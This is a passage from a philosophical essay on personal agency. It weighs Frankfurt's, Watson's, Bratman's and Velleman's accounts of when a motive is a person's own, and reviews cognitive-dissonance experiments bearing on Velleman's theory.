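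An addict can't help taking his drug, but Frankfurt didn't count this as a volitional necessity, because he held that the addiction coerces the addict from outside his will. His main examples of volitional necessity come from love, which he defined as an involuntary concern for the good of something for its own sake. The object of love can be a person, an ideal or a tradition. Someone who loves in this way can't help caring, or being wholeheartedly in favour of caring. He can't try to stop, because nothing in him would move him to try.

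Frankfurt used this to answer both regresses. The question of ownership ends because the lover has no reservations, so what he must want is also what he wants to want. The question of authority ends because, according to Frankfurt, love creates reasons without needing any itself. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are.

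He supported this with a regress argument. Something is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences don't count. But to know whether the difference is important, we would need to know whether that difference itself makes an important difference, and so on. Frankfurt concluded that nothing is important in itself. Importance has to rest on a plain fact about what someone already cares about, and a person who suspended all his convictions to work out impartially what to care about couldn't begin.

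That argument shows at most that judgements of importance can't rest only on other judgements of importance, not that they have to rest on what people care about. Pain, for example, might matter because of what it is like. Frankfurt would say that it matters to us because we can't help caring about it, while a realist about reasons would say that we care about it because it matters. The regress argument is compatible with both views.

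Frankfurt also made the regress easier to stop by stipulating that the lovers in his discussion never waver. He thought that people are so ambivalent that often the best one can say is that part of someone loves a thing and part of him doesn't. For people who are ambivalent, we still have to ask which part represents the person.

A harder case is the lapsed Baptist, who sees no harm in beer but feels some guilt. Suppose he finds that he can't lift the glass. This could be a volitional necessity or the remains of his upbringing, and the inability alone doesn't show which. Frankfurt distinguishes love from compulsion by whether the person wholeheartedly supports the inability, and he adds that the person can't help this support either. But the woman who believes that women ought to be subordinate to men may also be unable to contradict her husband, and unable to help approving of herself for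 it. Since Frankfurt doesn't care how people came to be as they are, he has to say that her submissiveness is her own. His view is consistent, but it implies that the results of indoctrination are the victim's own if the indoctrination is thorough enough.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper discusses a utilitarian who believes she should always do whatever produces the most good overall, but discovers that she can't bring herself to do what utility requires. Frankfurt took such an inability to reveal a deep commitment. Piper replies that it shows only that the woman was wrong to think she would do anything for utility. The two descriptions are closer than they look, because Frankfurt insisted that people often don't know what they love and have to find out. But the utilitarian can discover that her will has a limit without knowing whether she should be glad of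 it.

Velleman worried instead, in "Identification and Identity", that people who identify with some of their motives and cast out others are often deceiving themselves about who they are. Peeters recounts Velleman's example of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt's remedy for such a conflict is to side with one of the desires and separate oneself from the other. Velleman thought the Rat Man had separated himself from his hatred in roughly this way, and that doing so had made him ill. Frankfurt replied that identification, unlike repression, doesn't hide a desire in the unconscious.

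In the same essay, Velleman considered patients whom the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott had described as having a False Self. Such a person laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. He lacks authenticity, because his behaviour doesn't express what he really feels, but he still has autonomy, the ability to govern himself. He works out what other people expect and acts accordingly. If anything, he has too much control over himself, whereas Velleman's addict has too little.

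The case suggests that Frankfurt's account of love answers a different question from the one Velleman began with. What a man can't help loving may show what he is really like, and so what it would be for him to be authentic, but it needn't explain what makes his behaviour his own doing. Frankfurt could reply that this man wholeheartedly cares about other people's approval, and so is being true to himself after all. That may be true of some such people, but we can know that this man, and not some alien force, is directing his life without knowing whether he loves approval.

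### Judging what is worth doing

Watson gave his own answer in 1975, which was that a person's judgements of value, as distinct from his desires, express his own point of view. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking this at all worth doing. Watson described two systems. The first consists of the ends and principles that, together with the person's factual beliefs, lead him to judge what he should do, all things considered. The second consists of whatever actually moves him. He acts unfreely when the second system leads him to do something that he rejects on the basis of the first.

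This theory avoids the hierarchy because the smoker's judgement that she should go back inside is about an action, not a desire. Watson also argued that nobody can be alienated from all of their values at once, because a person needs some values in order to reject others. And if someone really does reject an end or a principle, it is no longer one of their values.

Velleman objected in 1992 that people can be alienated from their values even while those values continue to influence them. His examples are someone who recoils from his own materialism or sense of sin. Watson could say that these aren't really the person's values, since he disowns them. But whenever the materialist looks at his neighbour's house, he still judges that his neighbour has done better in life. If this judgement doesn't count as his own because he disowns it, we need to know what makes the disowning his own. If it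 does count as his own, then his values include one that he experiences as foreign.

Watson describes a person's values as the principles and ends that he would pick out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Piper agrees that an end that really is defensible needs no further defence. But calling an end defensible doesn't make it so, and someone might calmly and sincerely say that howling at the moon defines a good life for him. She argues that without reasons for holding these values and for putting them ahead of desires, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values.

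Piper also asks why a person's values should be what represents him. If reason and desire are independent sources of motivation, it seems an open question which he identifies with. Her own view was that whichever source causes an action expresses the self for that moment, even if reason disapproves. That can't be right as it stands, because every craving that moved an addict to act would then express him. But she is right that Watson assumed an answer. Frankfurt's lectures give another reason to doubt Watson's answer. Many things that a person recognises as valuable don't fit into his life, and he may reasonably take no interest in them.

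In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper defends one part of Frankfurt's picture against Watson. She points out that one consideration in favour of an action is that it fits the kind of person one hopes to be. If so, deliberating about an action can include reflecting on oneself.

Watson came to think that his theory was too rationalistic. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he accepted that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, because they are fun or thrilling. For example, someone stays out dancing until four in the morning before a day at work. She thinks it would have been better to go home at midnight, but she isn't at all sorry. Nothing compelled her to stay, and she isn't a passive observer of her desire to dance. If her judgement about what was best defined her own point of view, we would have to treat the dancing as alien to her,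 which is absurd. Saying that she must value dancing more than she admits doesn't help, because "valuing" something would then just mean doing it wholeheartedly, and we would still have to explain what that is.

### Policies and a life over time

Bratman looked for the answer in planning. A policy, as he uses the word, is an intention that applies to a kind of occasion rather than a single one, such as an intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. Some policies, which Bratman calls self-governing, are about one's own deliberation. The woman outside the bar may have a policy of not treating her craving as a reason when she decides what to do, even if the craving persists. Bratman holds that when such policies guide someone's thinking about what to do, that person is governing himself.

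Such a policy is a commitment to reason in a certain way, which makes it different from both a second-order volition and a judgement of value. Someone who judges that teaching and medicine are equally worth doing can settle the matter by committing herself to medicine, and from then on she gives special weight to whatever helps her to become a doctor.

Bratman explains why a policy can speak for someone when a desire doesn't by appealing to the fact that people exist for a long time. Following a tradition that goes back to John Locke, he holds that what makes someone the same person from year to year consists at least partly in psychological connections, such as the one between forming an intention and later carrying it out, and in the persistence of attitudes. The role of policies is to create and support such connections by coordinating what someone does this week with what she did last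 week and what she will do next year. So when a policy guides her, Bratman thinks, she is guided by something that helps make her one agent over time. On this view, the policy's standing comes from this role and not from her endorsement of it, since appealing to endorsement would restart the regress. Premise 3, that an endorsing motive must first be the person's own in the same sense, is therefore false.

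An addiction can organise a life too. An addict may plan his day around the drug, save for it and choose his friends because of it, and his craving may connect the years of his life more firmly than any policy does. Bratman can reply that the addict's plans organise his life, and the craving only supplies their object. Intentions are also subject to demands that desires aren't. It is normal to have two desires that can't both be satisfied, but someone who intends to do two incompatible things needs to resolve the conflict. This difference is real, but it may not help the addict much if his plans are consistent and all aimed at getting heroin.

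Bratman also requires that a person be satisfied with a self-governing policy, meaning that his other self-governing policies don't conflict with it. Suppose a man has a policy of putting his family first and another of never turning down work. Each organises a large part of his life, so we can't tell from their role which one represents his standpoint when they conflict. Bratman took the idea of satisfaction from Frankfurt but relies on it less. The depressed man has no interest in changing his desires, but if he has no policy about them either, his lack of interest doesn't count as endorsement. The condition only requires the absence of conflict, so it doesn't add another attitude that would need endorsing.

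Bratman's account doesn't exclude everyone whose satisfaction comes from exhaustion. After her many defeats, Greenspan's writer could adopt a policy of treating her need to concentrate as a reason to smoke. The policy would coordinate her working life quite well, and if she has no other policy against it, Bratman has to say that it speaks for her. He might be right, since she would have settled on it and it would guide her. But Greenspan thinks she may have reached it by hiding the harms of smoking from herself, and if so, she would still lack a good reason to follow it.

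Another difficulty is that a policy can keep governing a person after she has come to reject it. Suppose a woman decided at twenty never to count tiredness as a reason to stop working. At fifty she still turns down holidays automatically, but she believes the policy was foolish and wishes she could be rid of it. If she has adopted a new policy of taking rest seriously, it challenges the old one, so she isn't satisfied with the old policy and it no longer represents where she stands. The new one may not represent it yet either, as long as the old one still governs much of what she does. That seems a fair description of someone in the middle of changing.

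But suppose she hasn't yet formed a new policy, and only judges that the old one is foolish and wants to be rid of it. On Bratman's definition, only a conflicting policy disturbs satisfaction, so the old policy still represents where she stands even though she rejects it. He could widen the definition to count her judgement and her wish, but then a policy would represent where she stands only as long as she didn't reject it in any way. We would have to ask whether her rejection was really hers, and the example of the materialist who recoils from his own values shows how hard that question is.

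People still have some reason to keep their old policies. Bratman argued that intentions need some stability, because a plan can't coordinate anything if someone reconsiders it every morning. This gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider whenever a friend offers her a cigarette. But it is a reason against reconsidering too easily, and the woman of fifty has reconsidered with thirty years of evidence.

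Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. In middle age he does beg her. She may well be bound to refuse, but if so, it is because of her promise to the young man. The older man made no promise and no longer shares the ideals, so it would be odd to tell him that the policy is still his because it once organised his life.

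## The desire to act in accordance with reasons

The woman of fifty can reject her old policy because she can step back from it and ask whether it was foolish. People can do the same with their decisions and values. In his 1992 essay, Velleman argued that something must move a person to step back from a motive and assess it. He thought that this, rather than any of the motives she is assessing, might play the part of the agent.

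### Reviewing motives and adding weight

Velleman thought that when a person's motives conflict, she decides which has the better reasons behind it and adds her own force to it. With that added force, a weaker motive can outweigh a stronger one.

Whatever plays the agent's role must direct every review of her motives, however high in the hierarchy, because the agent always does the reviewing. It must also be a motive she can't disown.

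Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the functional role of the agent. This desire is a governing motive, meaning that it concerns how a person's other motives lead to action. It leads her to ask what can be said for acting on each of them and to keep comparing the answers. Once she has reached a verdict, it adds its own force to the motive that the better reasons support.

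Watson's objection that second-order volitions only add more contenders seems to apply to the desire to act in accordance with reasons too, but this desire doesn't favor either side until the agent has assessed her reasons. If the woman outside the bar has a second-order volition, wanting her craving to lose, it favors going back inside whatever she learns. Her desire to act in accordance with reasons favors going back inside only as long as she judges that she has better reason to do so. If her doctor told her that she had a month to live, she might judge that she now had better reason to enjoy the cigarette, and the same desire would then favor lighting up.

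Velleman exempts this one motive from premise 1 of the three-premise argument, that a motive is the agent's own only if she endorses it. Her ordinary desires still need the support of this governing motive, but the governing motive itself needs no support, because she has no standpoint from which to withhold it.

### Trying to step outside it

Suppose the woman comes to think she spends too much of her life looking for reasons, and asks herself whether she should stop caring about them. She considers what her life would be like if she did. She might be more spontaneous and sleep better, but she might also manage her money badly. These considerations can move her only if she still wants to do what she has reason to do. So if she decides to get rid of that desire and succeeds, the desire itself will have led her to do it.

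Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, compared examining one's concern for reasons to looking in a mirror at the point between one's eyes. A person sees that point at a distance, but she is also looking from it. Similarly, she can examine her concern for reasons and may even dislike it, but she relies on it when she examines it.

An agent can lose the desire to act in accordance with reasons without rejecting it. Velleman accepted that someone may decide to stop functioning as an agent, for example by taking drugs or falling asleep. But while she is asleep she isn't assessing any of her motives, so she can't be rejecting this one.

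This argument covers only rejection that comes from an assessment. A woman might also feel a sudden disgust at how calculating she is, without weighing anything. Velleman could reply that the disgust is just one more thing that happens to her until she has considered it and agreed with it. That is plausible, but it assumes that assessing a feeling is what makes it hers, which someone who doubts the theory will also doubt.

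Even if every assessment has a motive, it may not be the same motive each time. An agent may question one desire because she is afraid of embarrassing herself and another out of curiosity. Velleman needs these assessments to have a motive in common. The best evidence that they do is that in each she responds to considerations as reasons, although it is disputed whether this requires a motive or only a capacity.

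In an essay on Kant in *Self to Self*, a collection of his papers, Velleman makes a related point about the requirement to act for reasons. Someone who asks why she should act for reasons is asking for a reason, so she has already conceded what she meant to question. He notes that this rules out one way of escaping the requirement but doesn't show that anyone is subject to it. Similarly, it is unclear whether a motive has any authority just because nobody can disown it.

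### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are only an illustration, since desires don't come in units. Suppose the woman outside the bar has a desire to smoke with a strength of 6 and a desire for health with a strength of 4. These desires alone would make her smoke. But she judges that the reasons for protecting her health are stronger, so her governing motive adds its strength to the desire for health. If the governing motive has a strength of 3, the total for health is 7 against 6 for smoking, and she goes back inside. If it has a strength of only 1, the total for health is 5, and she shows weakness of will by smoking against her own judgement. The governing motive changes what she does only if its strength is greater than 2, the difference between the two desires.

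Her judgement determines which desire the governing motive supports, but not how strongly. If she had judged that the reasons for smoking were better, a governing motive of 3 would have made smoking win by 9 to 4. The example therefore separates a desire's strength from the authority she gives it. It also shows a limit of the argument about stepping outside. A governing motive of 1 is just as hard to disown as one of 3, so a motive she can't disown may still never win.

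The man who ended a friendship out of unnoticed resentment also had a governing motive, which may have been strong, but it contributed nothing because he never assessed his resentment. Velleman's addict is more like the woman whose governing motive is too weak. He took part in the conflict but lost, and when he complains that the craving was stronger than he was, he is almost literally right.

That seems right about addicts but too lenient towards everyone else. Someone who stays in bed when she thinks she ought to get up doesn't usually feel like a bystander. Velleman can say that she was partly involved. In his 2004 replies, he held that behaviour counts as action to the extent that it resembles the clearest cases of action, and that the context determines how close the resemblance must be.

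He also explained weakness of will there differently from the numerical example. A person can respond to considerations as reasons without thinking of them as reasons, so Velleman argued that she may be wrong about which considerations are influencing her as reasons. The woman may sincerely judge that she has stronger reason to protect her health, while the thought that she always smokes with these friends weighs more with her than she realises. In that case her governing motive supports smoking after all, and smoking wins by 9 to 4.

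People probably go wrong in both ways. But if an agent can be mistaken about which side she has backed, being moved by her governing motive isn't the same as following her own judgement about what is best.

### Reasons as what makes an action intelligible

We still need to know how she tells which considerations are reasons. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argued that a desire to act for reasons merely "as such" can't guide anyone. Nobody could play a game knowing only that its object was to win, or search for something described only as "the quarry". Winning has to consist in something, such as checkmating the other player's king. Similarly, a reason justifies an action by showing that it meets a standard of correctness, so without a standard nothing can be a reason. Velleman used this argument against philosophers who try to define rationality by an inclination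 to do whatever is rational, but it counts equally against his own 1992 formula unless he has something to add to that formula.

Velleman's addition came from an earlier book, which argued that the central motive in all human behaviour is a desire for self-knowledge. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of that 1989 book of the same title, explains his thesis by distinguishing two ways of getting true beliefs. We can change our beliefs to fit the facts, or change the facts to fit our beliefs. Velleman held that people satisfy their desire for self-knowledge mainly in the second way.

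On Velleman's view, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense. By "make sense" he means that the person could explain the action in ordinary psychological terms, by citing her motives and circumstances. The definition would be circular if the phrase meant "there is good reason to do it", as it often does in conversation. In *Self to Self*, he gives the example of someone who goes to nightclubs because he is interested in jazz. His interest may simply move him to go, but he can also go on the grounds that he is interested in jazz, because he sees that this would explain his going.

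The philosopher Jonathan Dancy asked how such a theory could allow for reasons against doing something. Velleman replied that such reasons are considerations that make an action harder to understand. If Dancy knows he doesn't need new shoes, his shopping for them is more puzzling, and he might well ask himself, "What am I doing?"

In Velleman's theory, a person's understanding of his action comes before the action and helps to produce it. He makes sure he knows what he is doing by not acting until he knows what he is going to do. He looks for an action he could explain and comes to expect that he will do it. Because he wants to understand his behaviour, he then has an extra incentive to do what he expects. Velleman used this incentive to explain the additional force that the agent puts behind one of his motives.

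It also leads to a view of what the self is. When someone asks which of the events in his body were his own doing, he is reasoning about causes. *Self to Self* contains the argument that whatever does this reasoning is what he will think of as "me". So the self that causes his actions must be his faculty of causal understanding, which is his ability to understand events in terms of what caused them. He can't step outside this any more than he could step outside the desire for reasons, because to ask why he wants to understand himself is already to try to understand himself. (Velleman later looked to experiments in social psychology for evidence that people have such a motive.)

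### What makes behaviour an action

Many people would say they don't care much about understanding themselves, so it may seem odd that this motive should determine their reasons. In 1996 Velleman answered by arguing that action has a constitutive aim, an aim that behaviour must have to count as action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes the thought behind this kind of argument. Practical reasoning is about what to do, and to do something is to act, so we should be able to learn what practical reasoning is like from the nature of action.

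Velleman took belief as his model. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that it is raining, someone who imagines it, and someone who believes it all regard it as true in some sense, but he thought they do so for different purposes. The first wants to explore a possibility and the second to entertain himself, while the believer, or his mind on his behalf, is trying to get the truth right. Evidence is therefore a reason for anyone who has beliefs about the matter, and we don't have to prove separately that he ought to be interested in the truth. If nothing in a person is trying to get the truth right, he has no beliefs about the matter and isn't being irrational.

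Chess works in the same way. Someone playing against a sensitive eight-year-old may hope to lose, but he has to keep pursuing checkmate, however feebly, or the child will notice that he has stopped playing. Reasons for sacrificing a pawn apply to him as long as he is playing, whatever sort of person he is.

Velleman hoped this would get around a dispute, started by the philosopher Bernard Williams, over whether a person's reasons depend on what he already wants. If they do, a man who cares nothing for other people may have no reason to help them. If they don't, we need to explain what is irrational about failing to care. Velleman thought that reasons for acting do depend on a motive, but one that everyone who acts has. Philip Clark explains in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* that the demands of practical reason would then be objective in the limited sense that they would hold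 for anyone who can have reasons, though they wouldn't exist apart from all motives.

To find the aim, Velleman compared two ways of catching a glass. A child accidentally knocks it off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you have fully realised that it is falling. Then an older child picks up the glass and calls "Here, catch!" You make the same movement, again with the goal of stopping the glass from breaking. Since the goal is the same, having a goal can't be what makes the second catch an action in the full sense. He thought the difference was that you consciously control only the second catch, and that nobody consciously controls his behaviour without aiming to.

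Velleman considered the ancient view that every action aims at the good, and rejected it. If "good" just means whatever the agent is after, it doesn't specify any aim. If it means something more definite, the view implies that nobody can act for an end he thinks is bad, and Velleman believed that people can. Conscious control isn't an end you have in view when you catch the glass, either. He compared action to work in a company, which needs workers to make things and managers to direct the workers.

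Conscious control, as he described it, comes from knowing what you will do before you do it. Your inclination to be in control holds back your other motives until you accept that you are going to catch the glass. The inclination then adds its force to theirs, because you now expect to catch it. In the numerical example, the governing motive's 3 is added to one side at this point. Until then, the woman's desires may be pulling in different directions, and she hasn't settled on what she is going to do.

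Velleman later called the end of this essay "tortured" and "unworkable", and by his 2004 replies he took the aim of action to be making sense of what one is doing. More importantly for the regress, he also withdrew his 1996 view that the aim might belong to a system within the person and not to the person himself. Someone can stand back from such a system and regret how it works, as he can with his allergy to cats, so an aim of that kind wouldn't end the regress. Velleman therefore said that the inclination towards this aim plays the role of the agent, so that nobody can be alienated from it.

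Alfred Mele objected that nobody had shown action to resemble belief in this respect. Velleman admitted that he had no deductive proof, but said that the analogy is justified by what it explains, such as how a person can bring something about and why the future seems open to someone who is deliberating. How good such explanations are depends on the alternatives, and there is another explanation for the two catches. You could decide to let the glass drop when the older child throws it, but you have no time to stop your hand when the younger one knocks it off the table. This ability to hold back may explain the difference without a special aim.

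### Some reason or the best reason

Velleman needs his governing motive to be inescapable and to favor some motives over others, and it isn't obvious that one desire can do both. A desire to act for some reason or other is hard to escape, but almost any action would satisfy it. The woman outside the bar has a reason to smoke, since she would enjoy it, and a reason to go back inside. If her governing motive supports any action for which she has a reason, it adds 3 to both sides, and smoking still wins by 9 to 7. To choose between them, she needs a desire to act for the *best* reason, but people seem able to lose that desire without ceasing to be agents.

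The essay on Kant in *Self to Self* contains a good example, though Velleman uses it to make a different point. Someone who keeps fit by swimming twice a week wakes up and doesn't feel like going. He sniffles, hoping to find that he has a cold, looks out of the window for a blizzard, and tries to remember whether he has an appointment. He must want a reason, or he would go back to sleep. He also has standards, because he won't accept "I don't feel like it", which is true on nearly every morning when he is supposed to swim. But he isn't trying to find out what he has most reason to do.

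A defender could say that reviewing one's motives already involves comparing them. If the woman asks whether she should go on caring about the best reasons, she presumably wants to know what the balance of reasons favours, and so she still cares about it. That is true if this is what she wants to know. But like the swimmer, she may ask only whether she has a good enough excuse to stop comparing her reasons, and do so once she finds one.

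The later version of the theory does better, because actions can make more or less sense. Velleman held that somebody who no longer cares that one option is more intelligible than another has stopped deciding what to do. If so, a single aim could be inescapable and still favour one option over another. The case of belief gives this some support, since a person who wants to know whether a rumour is true can't collect the evidence for it and ignore stronger evidence against it.

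However, people often settle for an option that makes enough sense. A man choosing between two films wants his choice to make sense, but if either film would be a sensible choice, he can decide on one without asking which makes more sense for him. The motive that nobody can give up may therefore be too easily satisfied to resolve the conflicts that Velleman introduced it to resolve.

### Making sense of bad behaviour

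Bad behavior is often intelligible. If an irritable man shouts at a waiter, nobody who knows him is puzzled, and he needn't be either. The woman outside the bar smoked for years and quit only a month ago, so lighting up with her friends would be in character. If her governing motive supports whatever is most intelligible, it may well support smoking, in which case she will have most reason to smoke against her doctor's advice.

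Velleman distinguished between reasons why and reasons for. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man's hands tremble without being a reason for him to tremble. Velleman's theory concerns explanations that cite a person's motives, so it doesn't count the disease as a reason for trembling. But irritability and a fondness for cigarettes do belong to the kind of psychological explanation he had in mind.

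Velleman did have an argument for connecting intelligibility with justification. Philosophers tend to assume that we justify an action by showing that it is a means to something we want, but he gave examples that don't fit this. A man whistles because he is happy, worries about someone's problems because they are friends, or turns down wine because he doesn't drink. These answers seem to give reasons by showing how the action fits the person. The last one is useful to the woman outside the bar. If she comes to think of herself as someone who doesn't smoke, refusing a cigarette will make sense to her for that reason. In *Self to Self*, Velleman claims that describing ourselves in such ways can help make the descriptions true, within limits. A man who thinks of himself as interested in jazz may become interested in it, but he won't become Napoleon by thinking that he is.

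"Because I'm irritable" explains the shouting as well as "because I'm happy" explains the whistling, but most people would take the first as an excuse at best. It would also be strange if the woman's reason to protect her lungs got weaker whenever she found it hard to believe that she had really given up smoking.

Other people may put some pressure on the irritable man to change. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Velleman argued in his later book *How We Get Along* that we need a shared way of life to understand ourselves, and that this favours ways of life in which people are open with one another and treat one another as equals. But an irritable man can live for decades among people who understand him well and still be irritable. Velleman also accepts in *Self to Self* that someone who has developed the wrong interests and commitments may have reason to act immorally.

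Matthew Silverstein argues in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* that practical reasoning does not have to present considerations as justifying an action. If he is right, the jazz enthusiast can decide to go to a nightclub without thinking, "This justifies my going." But the consideration that moves him may still fail to justify anything.

By 2004, Velleman had conceded part of this. He wrote that people can be unable to withdraw from their drive to understand themselves even if they don't approve of it, or of treating what it responds to as reasons. Borrowing an idea from Nishiten Shah, he suggested that people go on to adopt a norm of doing what makes sense, because adopting it endorses something they already do and makes them do it more consistently. He admitted that far fewer people would accept this norm than would agree that it is wrong to believe falsehoods.

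Intelligibility is more convincing as an account of what it takes for someone to be involved in what he does. The man who ended a friendship out of resentment didn't know why he was saying what he said, and it is natural to think that this is why he seems to have taken no part in ending it. If he had known he was resentful and gone ahead because of it, he would have ended the friendship himself, though he would have behaved no better.

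The addict is harder to explain on this version. He knows that he is addicted, so his reaching for the needle makes complete sense to him. Velleman can say that he understands it only as a spectator, much as you understand your reflex once your hand has caught the glass. His understanding doesn't guide him, because he would inject himself anyway. But in the original example the addict also forms an intention to inject, and in 1996 Velleman took an intention to be a kind of knowledge that helps cause the action it is about. If the addict has an intention in that sense, his understanding did guide him to the needle, and the theory no longer explains why he seems like a spectator.

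### A self that everyone shares

Frankfurt objected that practical reason can't be anyone's self because it is the same in everyone. The things a man can't help loving distinguish him from other people, who all share his ability to weigh reasons. If we took away everything particular to him and left only this ability, it seems that nothing would be left of him.

Velleman replied that "self" refers to different things in different contexts. In the introduction to *Self to Self*, he describes three. Sometimes a person's self is his self-image, including the traits he thinks make him who he is. When a person talks about his past and future selves, he means the people whose experiences he can remember or anticipate from the inside. When he asks whether he did something himself or it merely happened to him, he is asking about a cause, which Velleman takes to be the person's capacity for understanding.

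A person can lose his sense of his distinctive personality and still be aware of himself. Someone who has lost his faith and left his profession may say that he no longer knows who he is, but he has no trouble remembering that he was the one who left. According to *Self to Self*, self-esteem and self-respect also have different objects, because self-esteem depends on traits such as being clever or strong, whereas self-respect requires only a person's thought that he is somebody. Frankfurt's objection therefore works only if the self that causes a person's actions must be his distinctive personality, and Velleman sees no reason to assume that.

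He is probably right about the cause of action. Everyone's heart does the same job, but each person depends on their own. People also apply their understanding to different lives, so a jazz lover and someone who hates jazz may share a governing motive but spend their evenings in different places.

But the reply limits what Velleman can claim to have explained. The man with a False Self understands and controls his laughter, but Frankfurt could still ask whether it expresses anything about him, and Velleman can't answer by pointing to a motive that everyone shares. When the woman outside the bar says that she identifies with her wish to stay off cigarettes, she may mean that she has weighed it against her craving and backed it. She may also mean that the wish is part of who she is. To explain that, Velleman has to appeal to her self-image, which she can examine and reject like any other part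 of her.

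## Psychological evidence for a motive to make sense of oneself

Velleman's theory depends on the psychological claim that people want to understand what they do and that this desire helps to produce their behaviour. He found that most philosophers didn't believe this claim, so in his 2000 essay "From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy" he reviewed several decades of experiments to see whether they supported it.

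### What the motive would predict

Velleman took his hypothesis from Prescott Lecky, a Columbia psychologist whose book *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky thought that people feel secure only in a world they can understand, and that their picture of the world centres on themselves. His example is an intelligent pupil who can't learn to spell despite long tutoring. According to Lecky, the pupil came to accept that he was a poor speller, and now misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal: doing otherwise wouldn't fit his idea of himself. Velleman thought this was exaggerated, since bad spelling and honesty have many causes, but he hoped that Lecky's motive was one of them. He admitted that his philosophical reasons for hoping so were not evidence.

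If people have a motive to make sense of themselves, someone who can't explain what he has just done should look for an explanation, and may even invent one. People should also tend to do what fits their idea of themselves, even if that idea is false or unflattering.

The motive to make sense of oneself is hard to observe in ordinary life. When an angry man shouts, he does what his anger makes him do and also what he would expect of himself, so we can't tell whether the expectation mattered. Experimenters separate the two by misleading people about what they feel or why they acted. Velleman called the resulting evidence indirect for this reason. He compared it to the "knocks and shudders" of a mechanism under stress. We can learn how the mechanism works from these, although we aren't seeing it run normally.

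### One dollar or twenty

In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people perform an extremely tedious task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 went on thinking the task was tedious, but those paid $1 came to believe it was enjoyable. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions don't fit together, which they may relieve by changing their minds.

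Velleman preferred a version by Elliot Aronson, who said that the participants' behaviour clashed with what they would have expected of themselves. Someone who finds a task boring expects to say so. Velleman added that the participants also couldn't explain why they had said the opposite. The real cause was the experimenter's authority, but people badly underestimate that kind of pressure. Those offered $20 thought the money was explanation enough, although most of them probably wouldn't have lied for $20 from a stranger. Those offered $1 didn't think it was enough, so they explained what they had said by deciding that they had meant it. They also had to deceive themselves about when they had formed this opinion, because an opinion formed afterwards can't explain the lie.

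Daryl Bem thought that no discomfort was needed to explain these results. If we saw a man praise a task for $1, we would conclude that he probably liked it, and Bem argued that people often learn about their own attitudes in the same way. Velleman replied that nobody works out the answer to a question without wanting to know it, so Bem's account also presupposes a desire for self-knowledge. But people make many inferences without wanting to know the answer, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained. Even if the participants were curious about why they had lied, this doesn't show that the same curiosity guides what people do next.

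There are also less intellectual explanations. It looks foolish to lie for a dollar, so the participants may have changed their minds to protect their self-esteem. Velleman accepted that this might be part of the explanation, but denied that it was the whole explanation. The participants may also have wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter, in which case they needn't have changed their minds at all.

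In 1972, Snyder and Ebbesen tested dissonance theory against Bem's account by drawing some participants' attention to their original attitudes. They expected this to produce more attitude change if dissonance theory was right, because the participants would notice the clash, and less if Bem was right. Their results favoured Bem. Velleman answered that a participant who remembers her original opinion will also find it harder to explain a sudden change of mind. He thought she would adopt whatever view of the situation made the most sense overall, and that we have no formula for predicting which view that will be. He may be right, but his defence makes the hypothesis harder to test.

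### The test in 39 laboratories

Velleman wrote that researchers had replicated the 1959 effect hundreds if not thousands of times. Later experimenters mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. The theory was that people who argue for something they don't believe can explain it by the fact that they were ordered to, but lack that explanation if they chose freely. Many of these studies were small. One by Croyle and Cooper in 1983 had ten people in each group and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, more than five times the typical effect in social psychology.

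*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment based on that study. The researchers recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and 3,822 remained after exclusions. At most laboratories, the experimenters told one group of students to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. They asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they could refuse. A third group could also refuse but wrote about other policies.

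Being free to refuse made no difference to the students' opinions. On a nine-point scale, average support for the increase was 2.60 in the group that could refuse and 2.66 in the group that had received instructions. The first group did feel freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.50 against 4.44 in the second. Support in the third group was 2.14. So writing in favour of higher fees made students slightly more favourable to them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not they could explain the essay by saying that they had followed instructions.

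This counts against Velleman's interpretation, which relies on a difference between people who have a ready explanation and people who don't. A defender could say that the students who were free to refuse had an explanation too. They had read that a university committee already had enough arguments against the increase and now needed some in favour, so they could think of themselves as helping the committee. That is plausible, and Vaidis and colleagues didn't directly test the 1959 result, because they didn't vary payment. But if both groups could explain what they did, a need for an explanation can't be what changed their opinions. Vaidis and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the students partly persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

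Students who argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort and conflict than the third group. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's theory, which doesn't involve discomfort. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the increase, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort had changed their minds. This isn't decisive, because students who strongly opposed the increase may have been both more uncomfortable and harder to persuade.

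### Living up to a description

Velleman also needs evidence that people's ideas about themselves affect what they do next. Some of it comes from a 1975 study in which Miller, Brickman and Bolen repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be tidy. Both groups littered less at first. The children told that they ought to be tidy were soon littering as much as children who had been told nothing, but those told that they were tidy went on littering less.

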